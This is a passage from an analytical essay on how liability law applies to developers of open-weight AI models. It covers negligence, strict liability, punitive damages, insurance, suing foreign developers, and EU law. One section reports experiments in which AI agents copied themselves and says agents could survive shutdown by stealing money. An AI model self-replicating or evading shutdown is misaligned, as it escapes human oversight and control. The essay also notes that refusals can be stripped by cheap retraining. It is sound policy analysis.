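Under strict liability, the developer should choose the second release. Either disaster would take everything it owns, so the extra $4 trillion of damage costs it nothing. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might convince a jury that the developer took reasonable care. The developer would then owe nothing instead of going bankrupt, so that chance is valuable to it.

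The value depends on how much the care costs. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose one of three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost the developer under strict liability if victims were certain to win.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damages paid | Developer's total | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
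|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

Society as a whole would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one. If the rule is negligence instead, and juries regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing. That is less than the $60 million total for the basic programme, so it takes more care. But if juries insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million total, so it would do better to be negligent and risk bankruptcy.

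Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives a nearly insolvent developer a better incentive, but the developer's assets still limit how much it will spend on care. In Alder's case, filtering that satisfied a jury would save Alder the full $15 million instead of $7.5 million, yet it would still refuse to spend $50 million on that filtering. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the problem remains severe even under negligence, and cites it as one of the main reasons for regulating developers in advance.

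### Should a careful developer still have to pay?

Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, drafted a similar model bill in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would make frontier developers strictly liable if they cause a catastrophe.

#### Whether to release, and how carefully

One argument for strict liability depends on the difference between how carefully someone does a thing and how much of it they do, which economists call the care level and the activity level. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, Weil says, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for the harm even if they had driven carefully, so they would have a reason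 to weigh the danger added by the trip and the larger car.

The most important choice of this kind for an open-weight developer is whether to publish at all, and Weil doubts that courts would examine it under negligence. Ramakrishnan replies by citing the drug and cricket cases described earlier, and adds that releasing a model despite a serious known danger is more naturally described as carelessness than as too much activity. Society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, so judges don't question the decision to drive, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing AI that might behave dangerously. In the lawsuits so far over harmful chatbots, Ramakrishnan found developers arguing that they took reasonable precautions, but none arguing that the harm was impossible to predict or prevent.

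That reply is more convincing for a malfunctioning chatbot than for published weights. Many respected companies and universities publish weights, and governments and researchers have praised them for it. Alder could tell a judge that publishing weights is a normal practice that society accepts, as it does driving. Weil's worry that courts will not question the decision to release is therefore more serious for open weights than Ramakrishnan allows.

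Strict liability may not change the decision to release either, unless legislators change the law. Courts impose it for blasting with dynamite, where the person who takes the risk also sets off the explosion. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically don't extend it to manufacturers whose dangerous goods have left their hands, and a developer that publishes weights looks more like the seller of the dynamite than the blaster. Courts are also less likely to consider an activity abnormally dangerous if it is common, so strict liability becomes harder to impose as more developers publish powerful models.

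A statute could remove these obstacles, but someone would still have to define the dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. They differ mainly in how much harm to expect and how strong a reason the developer needs for releasing them, and a jury would weigh both under negligence anyway.

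#### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Strict liability can also stop releases that do more good than harm. In another invented case, publishing a model earns Alder $100 million, brings other people $1 billion in benefits and causes $500 million in expected harm. Society gains $600 million on balance. But if Alder had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $400 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private.

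Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection, especially for a technology with as many uses as AI. Weil would subsidise the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. In this case, a grant of a little over $400 million would get the model published. In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell called strict liability combined with subsidies "the right response in principle" for risky activities in general.

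In practice, someone would have to estimate the benefits of a model that strangers will use in ways nobody has thought of. Ramakrishnan adds that a general subsidy would not correct the developer's smaller decisions. For example, if people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, a developer that must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves has reason to make the model refuse too often, no matter how large its grant is. A grant tied to publishing the weights could offset the general pressure to keep models private, but it would not stop Alder from removing useful security knowledge before release.

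Weil is less firm about strict liability for open weights than about strict liability in general. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil called it plausible that developers should always be liable for misuse of open-weight models, but said this depends on how beneficial openness is. If a release helps people in general and makes criminals only a little more effective, Weil thinks liability might do more harm than good. This is much closer to Ramakrishnan's position than the labels suggest. They mainly disagree about whether to weigh the benefits of openness when deciding which activities fall under strict liability or when deciding whether a particular developer was careless.

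### Can courts charge for a disaster in advance?

Weil's main answer to the judgment-proof problem is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Because a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Weil would have courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

An AI system running a clinical trial might deceive and coerce people into taking part if volunteers were scarce. If a hundred of them each suffered $100,000 of harm, compensation would come to $10 million. If the jury also found that using the system had carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the hundred victims as punitive damages of $20 million each. A large company could pay the total, and the prospect of having to pay it would give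 the company a reason to consider the catastrophe beforehand.

American law is currently an obstacle, because courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts could change this, but that legislation is more likely to. Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has more information than a regulator had, because it has seen how the system failed.

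The scheme also depends on how often small accidents occur. Weil explained in the same interview that if the possible harm is $10 trillion and the most anyone can collect is $1 trillion, near misses have to be ten times as likely as the catastrophe for the scheme to work.

For Alder the ratio is also ten to one, since it has $5 billion and could cause $50 billion of damage. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a near miss would need to be about 10 per cent likely if every near miss led to a judgment, and about 33 per cent likely if victims succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. With open weights, many near misses would also go unnoticed, because nobody but the attacker may know when an attack with a downloaded model fails.

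Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of the proposal. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. The limit is sensible, but it gives the jury another hypothetical question to answer.

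### Can insurance make up for missing assets?

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could not get an affordable policy, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, could not deploy its model. This would give an insurer a say in the decision, and an insurer is likely to be more cautious than a company excited about its own product.

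In the first worked example, insurance could change Alder's decision without making it any richer. If Alder had to buy $50 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out $150 million without filtering and $75 million with it. If the premium reflected that difference, filtering would cost Alder $50 million and save it $75 million in premiums, so Alder would filter its data. The insurer would have to check the filtering and know how much it reduced the risk. It would also have to be able to pay $50 billion, and no insurer could pay for some of the catastrophes Weil has in mind.

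Published weights are hard to insure. An insurer worried about a hosted model can demand changes or refuse to renew the policy, and the developer can then switch the model off. If the insurer stops covering Alder's published model after a year, the copies remain in use, and anyone harmed later may have no insurance to claim against. Legislators could require developers to pay a single premium at release that covers harm for many years, but the insurer would have to guess what people will be able to do with the model long afterwards, and would probably charge a great deal or refuse to cover it.

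A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would have frontier AI firms share residual liability. It is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers help cover a failed insurer's claims. Other developers would then have a reason to care whether Alder filtered its data, but they would also pay for risks taken by a rival whose release they couldn't undo.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested a different approach, based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy a fixed amount of insurance and caps their liability. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Nuclear regulators can control those losses in other ways because they know how to make a power station safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil would still like a regulator as a backstop, which would set the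 insurance requirement and could ask a court to block a model whose risks were too large for insurance and punitive damages to handle.

### Open-weight developers have nobody to charge

A company that hosts its model can pass the cost of liability on to its customers. If it expects to pay $150 million and has 10 million subscribers, it can charge each $15 more. It can also charge a security firm more than a bakery, or require a business customer to cover certain losses by contract. Higher prices discourage some of the riskier uses.

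A developer that gives its weights away can do none of this. Brook and Crane pay nothing for Alder's model, and Alder doesn't know what they plan to do with it. Alder therefore has to account for the cost of everyone's use in one decision, before anyone downloads the model. Strong liability would act much like a tax on publishing. Developers might be able to bear it for models that have little capacity to harm strangers or whose safeguards survive retraining, but not for many others. A few companies could pay it with income from another business, such as renting out the computers that run the model.

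Weil recognises the difference. For hosted models, Weil would mostly let the companies involved settle by contract who bears the loss. Without such a contract, courts would have to decide who in the chain did most to create the danger. In Dunn's case that might be Alder, if its model had abilities that nobody else offered, or Brook, if several similar models were already available and only the refusals would have stopped Crane. This is a fair way to divide the blame, but Alder still has nobody to charge, so if the court chooses Alder, it must pay the damages from its own funds.

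### Does liability discourage developers from looking for dangers?

A developer that tests its model may find something that a plaintiff can later use against it. Ramakrishnan compares this to lawsuits over toxic chemicals, in which manufacturers have sometimes done better by not studying their products. A damaging test result can help victims prove that the product caused their illness. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Regulators can demand tests from makers of cars and chemicals, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. Society therefore relies heavily on developers to find out what their models can do.

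OpenAI ran worst-case tests of gpt-oss and published the results. A company more worried about damages might have skipped the tests or kept the results private. The public would then have known less about a model that OpenAI could not recall.

Negligence law also gives developers a reason to test their models before release. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If most developers came to test as OpenAI did, one that didn't would look careless. Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would rather keep private. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before a Google model. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that lawyers' investigations have helped to start car recalls.

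Strict liability would remove part of the problem, because victims would not have to show that the developer knew of the danger. But evidence of what the developer knew would still tend to increase the damages, and victims would still need evidence that the model caused their loss. Ramakrishnan therefore expects strict liability to make developers even less willing to create evidence of causation, since that evidence alone could lose them the case.

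Weil's closest reply is that strict liability rewards companies for finding new ways to reduce risk. Under negligence, a developer can stop once it has adopted the established precautions, but under strict liability it pays for whatever harm remains and so has reason to keep looking. This is a good answer for research before release but a weaker one for disclosure, because a developer can use what it learns to improve its own model without telling anyone else.

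The threat of damages creates its worst incentive after an open release. A company that finds a flaw in its hosted model can fix it and so reduce the damages it expects to pay. If Alder finds the same flaw on day 30, it can't fix the copies people have downloaded, and the discovery creates a record that it knew. Alder may pay least by staying silent, even though a private warning to the makers of cooling systems could save Dunn's stock.

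Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could change this calculation with extra damages for developers that failed to investigate or disclose a harm. They could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators, which would worry directors even if the company had no money left. Ramakrishnan still doubts that such penalties would be enough. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that stricter rules might be premature. By 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, Ramakrishnan wanted developers to have a legal duty to investigate risks and independent experts to have the power to check their work before anyone gets hurt.

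Weil still puts liability first, arguing that regulators know less than developers and have to decide earlier. But Weil accepts that some direct regulation of open-weight releases may be justified, because developers would not be held liable for some of the harms that follow from them. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so the threat of damages gives Meta no reason to consider it.

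## What if the developer is abroad, unknown or gone?

A liability rule has little effect on a developer that no court can reach. Chinese companies publish most of the capable open-weight models, and victims elsewhere would have trouble suing those companies and more trouble collecting from them. A foreign developer that does business in the victim's country is easier to hold liable than one that only posts its models online. Even in the victim's own country, courts may be unable to reach people who modify models anonymously or companies that have closed.

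### How many open-weight models are Chinese?

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models come from developers abroad, and names the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Chinese models also lead in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and grouped them by the location of the developer's headquarters. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones had 723 million. A year earlier, the American models led by 177 million to 97 million.

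The Chinese share depends on what one counts. Hugging Face (2026) looked at downloads across its whole site, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at research papers.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | Up to March 2026 | About 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives of those models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
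| Downloads on Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Open-weight use in papers that rely on one model family | 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

Download counts are a poor measure of danger, because about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. But Chinese developers also publish the largest models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about a Hugging Face report, compares releases from January to July 2026. The largest Chinese model released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion.

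The same article reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones. American courts can reach the companies that made these adaptations, even if they can't reach the original developer.

### Can an American court hear the case?

Suppose Alder is a Shanghai company that posted its weights on an American host, and Dunn's warehouse is in California. The court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. For that, Alder must have deliberately formed a connection with the place where Dunn sues, and Dunn's claim must relate to that connection.

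Posting a file that Californians can download may not be enough to give the state's courts jurisdiction. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court*, the body that licensed DVD encryption sued a man over the online publication of DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs. The Supreme Court of California (2002) held that the state's courts could not hear the case solely because of the posting. FindLaw's summary of the ruling, *Pavlovich v. The Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2002), explains that the man's knowledge that his conduct might harm industries centred in California did not by itself show that he had aimed it at the state. Alder could make the same argument about its weights.

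The argument is weaker if Alder also sells access to the model. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court let accident victims sue Ford in states where it marketed the same models of car, even though Ford had first sold the cars involved elsewhere. Dunn could argue that selling API access to customers in California gives Alder a similar connection to the state, even though Crane used a free copy. Alder would reply that a paid service and a downloaded file are different products.

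Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, for copyright infringement over Hailuo AI, a service that generates images and videos. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the defendants' application for an American trademark was enough to establish jurisdiction at that stage of the case. But MiniMax was running a hosted service with paying users. Copyright is also federal law, so the court could consider MiniMax's connections with the United States as a whole. Dunn's negligence claim falls under state law, so Dunn would normally need to show a connection with California in particular.

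Congress could remove that difference by letting victims sue under federal law, as the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would do. In the European Union, national rules mostly decide whether a court can hear a claim against a company from outside the bloc. Many of those rules allow a suit in the country where the damage happened, so someone in Dunn's position in Europe might find this step easier.

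### Delivering the lawsuit

Dunn must also serve Alder, which means formally delivering the lawsuit. For a defendant in China, this usually involves the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which each country designates an authority to receive foreign court papers. China has objected to delivery by post. In December 2025, in a case about counterfeit "Baby Shark" products, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that service by email was not allowed either.

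Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* (2026) explains that the treaty does not apply when a plaintiff can't find the defendant's address despite a diligent search. In that case, a South Korean entertainment company therefore won default judgments against 49 sellers it had served by email after failing to find their addresses, but not against two whose addresses it knew. Oddly, Dunn might be able to serve an anonymous Chinese modifier by email but not a well-known company such as DeepSeek.

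The film studios' case against MiniMax suggests how long service can take. The studios sued in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). In February 2026 they were still trying to serve MiniMax through the treaty, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeking service of complaint v. China-based MiniMax via Hague Convention* (2026). The same site reported in March that MiniMax's American lawyers had agreed to accept the papers. A defendant without American lawyers could have held out longer.

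Plaintiffs can avoid the treaty if the developer has an agent in the United States who can accept a lawsuit on its behalf. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint one before making an AI system available in the country, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Companies that want American customers would probably comply. A company that only posts weights could ignore the requirement, and Americans could still get copies from other people.

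### Collecting the money in China

If Alder has no assets outside China, Dunn needs a Chinese court to recognise the American judgment. CTILS's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments in China* notes that China has no treaty on recognising judgments with the United States or most EU countries. Without a treaty, Chinese courts require reciprocity, which until recently usually meant proof that the other country's courts had already enforced a Chinese judgment.

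Chinese courts now accept a looser test, which is whether the other country's law would allow a Chinese judgment to be enforced there. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* cites a count of 32 foreign judgments recognised in China between 2016 and 2025, compared with two in the previous decade. Shanghai's High People's Court recently upheld the recognition of a Delaware securities fraud judgment for more than $44 million, after a process that had taken seven years. Han Kun, the law firm that represented the winning side, calls it the first American judgment that a Chinese court has recognised under the looser test.

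Dunn might still fail. Chinese courts examine default judgments closely, and one refused to enforce an American default judgment because the parties had agreed to arbitration, according to Conflict of Laws' *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2026). Dunn had no agreement with Alder, but a company that accepted a licence with an arbitration clause could face the same refusal.

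Punitive damages are a more serious difficulty. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) reports that a court in Guangzhou recognised American judgments in part but refused to enforce the punitive damages. Weil relies on punitive damages to make developers consider catastrophes too large for them to pay for. If other Chinese courts take the same view, Weil's proposal would have little effect on a developer whose assets are all in China.

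### What gives a court leverage?

Dunn may do better by threatening something Alder wants outside China. American homeowners did this in a dispute over Chinese drywall that gave off foul gases and corroded their wiring. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re: Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2017) recounts how one manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, ignored the first suits. It appeared in court only after a default judgment in 2010, and then contested jurisdiction for years. Thirteen lawyers flew to Hong Kong to question its staff, and the sessions were so chaotic that the judge attended the next round in person.

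Taishan lost that argument in 2014 and then failed to attend a hearing on paying what it owed. The judge fined it $40,000 and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Anyone who broke the ban would owe a quarter of that year's profits. Taishan returned to the case about seven months later. Violation Tracker records that it agreed to pay $248 million in December 2019. The fine was trivial for a large manufacturer, so the ban was probably the stronger reason to return.

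A Chinese AI developer might have bank accounts, trademarks or a subsidiary in the United States, or be owed money by American API customers. Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, which gives it a strong reason not to defy an American court. But a court can't always treat a group of companies as one defendant. In the drywall case, the judge dismissed the claims against the group's state-owned parent because American law gave it immunity as part of a foreign state.

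If a lab earns its money in China and gives its weights away, an American judge has little to seize or forbid. Liability would therefore have the most effect on foreign developers that sell hosted services to Americans, even though those services are easier to monitor than downloaded copies.

### Anonymous modifiers and developers that no longer exist

Brook may be harder to find than Alder. Hugging Face reports that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order a host to hand over account records. If Brook used a throwaway email address and hid where the connection came from, those records might not identify Brook.

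Dunn might also find that the developer is a group of, say, 40 volunteers who contributed data, code or computing time, and that the group owns nothing. Dunn could sue individual members, but would have to show what each did carelessly and how it contributed to the loss. The threat of being sued might worry only the volunteers with a house or savings to lose.

Companies can close while people continue to use their models. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, victims can normally sue a company for three years after it dissolves and can sometimes recover money it distributed to shareholders. Three years may be long enough for most models, since Hugging Face cites research that found the average model held people's attention for about six weeks. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 2 million monthly downloads three years after its release. If its developer had dissolved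 soon after publishing it, someone harmed by a newly downloaded copy might have had nobody left to sue.

### What if an AI agent has no operator?

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or renting computers. Someone could start an agent on copied weights and abandon it, or an agent might copy itself to a machine that its operator doesn't control. Either way, Dunn would have no obvious person to sue for what the agent did next.

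Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told agents built on two open-weight models to copy themselves. The Llama agent produced a separate working copy in half of its trials, and the Qwen agent did so in 90 per cent. The researchers had also supplied the computer and the software. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was running them.

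It is still conjecture that an agent running on copied weights could survive for long by earning or stealing money and avoiding everyone who might shut it down. None of the incidents described above involved such an agent. A large model needs expensive processors, and whoever owns them can switch them off. That safeguard is weaker for small models, which could run on many hacked computers at once.

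More immediately, Dunn may be unable to tell whether an agent has no operator or one who is hiding. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose attaching identifiers to running AI systems, partly so that investigators know whom to contact after an incident. But Crane could leave the identifier off, and the scheme would then affect Crane only if banks, websites and cloud companies refused to deal with unidentified agents. That would also inconvenience people with legitimate reasons for privacy.

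Others have considered giving agents a legal status somewhat like a company's. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If an agent could own money, a court could order it to pay. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) objected in *Of, for, and by the people* that people could use such agents to shield themselves from liability. Their objection is persuasive for open weights, because Crane could set up an agent with no money and let it take the blame. Legal status would also help little if nobody could find the agent.

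### Would liability push users towards foreign models?

If liability led American developers to keep their weights private, people could download Chinese models instead. Hedlin makes this argument against an American ban on open weights, warning that a ban would worsen safety risks as Chinese models spread. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Liability is milder than a ban, but a developer that can't afford the expected damages would keep its weights private under either.

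There is good evidence that users switch quickly. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, describes a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that local accounts published between January and August. Chinese models were the basis for 49.3 per cent of them, up from 1.2 per cent of new releases in 2023, while the American share fell from 79.5 to 35.9 per cent. (Ma's article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but attributes the figures to Korean newspapers.)

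Lambert and Brand found a similar change on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Meta's share of the text processed by each month's ten most-used open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later. By then, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had more than half.

But these users switched while American weights were still available, and the figures contain no evidence that liability was the cause. The argument would be much stronger if a country or state tightened its liability rules, developers there then published fewer weights than similar developers elsewhere, and their former users moved to foreign open-weight models instead of hosted domestic ones. Some users would probably make that move. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times their download target for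 models of that size, so many people would have had to find a substitute without them.

The switch also has to make the public worse off. Attackers using Artex already preferred Chinese models, so withholding American ones probably wouldn't stop them or make them more dangerous. Lawful users would lose more, because a hospital harmed by a faulty American model can sue the developer at home, while one that had switched to a Chinese model would face all the obstacles described above.

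Withholding weights can still give defenders more time if the American model is well ahead of what people can already download. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, puts the best open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. Defenders might gain a few months to repair their systems if an American company kept a leading model private, but they would gain little if it withheld a model weaker than Kimi K3.

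Supporters of liability can also reply that a country's courts can reach the businesses that use a model there, wherever the model came from. Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the court could hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. A Californian hospital that used Qwen might be liable for Alibaba's carelessness. If the hospital instead used a model from a solvent American developer that was already a party to the case, the court would have to dismiss the claims against the hospital, unless the hospital had substantially modified or deliberately misused the model. That would give businesses a reason to choose domestic models, the opposite of what the substitution argument predicts.

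The bill's rule is harsh on small users because its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A hobbyist could be held liable in place of one of the world's largest technology companies. The bill would let deployers seek repayment from the developer, but a hobbyist would have as much trouble collecting in China as Dunn would. Crane is also a deployer and already liable for the attack, but Dunn would still have to find Crane and collect the money.

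## How do current laws and bills treat developers of open-weight models?

Current laws mostly regulate what developers of open-weight models do before release, and few would make a developer pay when a stranger misuses a copy. The main exception is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers commercially supplied software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Some bills before the US Congress would go further by letting officials block a release or making developers easier to sue. The provisions that matter most to a firm like Alder are those on who has to pay, whether open release is exempt, who is responsible for derivatives, and what the developer must do after release.

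### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts are still deciding case by case whether to do the same. The directive replaces rules from 1985, and each member state has to write it into national law.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes isn't covered, so Dunn could recover nothing for a warehouse of spoiled stock. A shopper who fell ill after eating some of that stock could try to claim.

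The shopper would have to show that the model was defective. European courts will ask how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect. That test suits a bystander better than the American one in *Gaines-Tabb*, where the court considered what a farmer expects of fertilizer. European courts can also presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules. If the model was defective, Alder would owe the full amount even though Crane's crime also contributed to the illness. The shopper's main difficulty would be persuading a court that a model is defective because it hacks on request after a stranger has retrained it.

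#### Which free models are exempt?

The directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research should therefore not be liable under it. If a company then builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

Alder's position is less clear. The directive's preamble gives two examples of commercial supply: charging a price, and taking personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A firm that gives its weights away to attract customers to its cloud business does neither. But supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity under the directive, so a court could decide either way. American products liability law is similarly unclear about free models with a commercial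 purpose.

#### Who answers for Brook's version?

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the level of risk.

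Removing a model's refusals clearly raises the risk, but a careful developer will have foreseen it. OpenAI assumed that people would do this to gpt-oss and tested the result. Under a literal reading, the modification would then fail the first test, and the modifier would not become a manufacturer. A developer that never considered the possibility could more easily shift responsibility to the modifier, which would put developers like OpenAI at a disadvantage for having anticipated the change.

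Brook would probably not be liable under the directive in any case. Brook posted the retrained model for free and, as far as anyone knows, not as part of a business, and so did not put it on the market in the directive's sense. The rule is more useful against a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result.

#### What must the developer do after release?

Under the directive, manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from missing software updates that were needed for safety and within their control. The directive defines control broadly enough to include merely being able to supply updates.

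Alder can supply an update by posting a repaired version on its page. If a researcher reports a dangerous flaw on day 30 and Alder does nothing, it could be liable for failing to supply a fix, even though it has no access to anyone's copy. If Alder posts the fix and Crane ignores it, Alder should not be liable, because the preamble says that manufacturers are not responsible for updates that the product's owner fails to install. This division is sensible because it requires only what a developer of open weights can do.

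A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, which would cover most models' useful lives. The new law's start date may cause more trouble. EU product rules usually apply to each individual item rather than to a type of product, so a toaster sold in 2027 falls under the new law even if its design dates from 2020. It is hard to say what counts as an individual item when a developer posted one file in November 2026 and people are still downloading it a year later.

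In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. That would have helped people like Dunn, who fall outside the product rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Dunn's claim in Europe would therefore depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

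### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no compensation. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires companies with a very large number of users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission for services with more than 700 million monthly users, so those models would not qualify.

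The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest it. The developer of such a model must test it against hostile use, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft matters little if the developer is about to publish the weights. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, but developers have since released much larger open-weight models.

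Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Alder could comply with a withdrawal order by taking down the model's download page, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. If ordered to recall the model, Alder could only ask people who had already downloaded it to delete their copies.

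In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus. They would mainly delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, and would not remove the open-source exemptions or change the 10²⁵ threshold.

#### When does a modifier become responsible?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties are in principle limited to the modification.

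Harmful modifications need far less computing power than the guidelines require. The computing power used to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so the longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 0.05 per cent of the original computing power, or one six-hundredth of what the guidelines require. Removing refusals usually takes even less. Brook would have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, and the only risk assessment those rules require for Brook's version would be Alder's own.

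Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines computing power with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a change introduces or increases risks. Anyone who met this test would become both a developer under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Brook's cheap modification could meet the test because it made the model more dangerous. Smaller companies would get simpler paperwork but still be fully liable.

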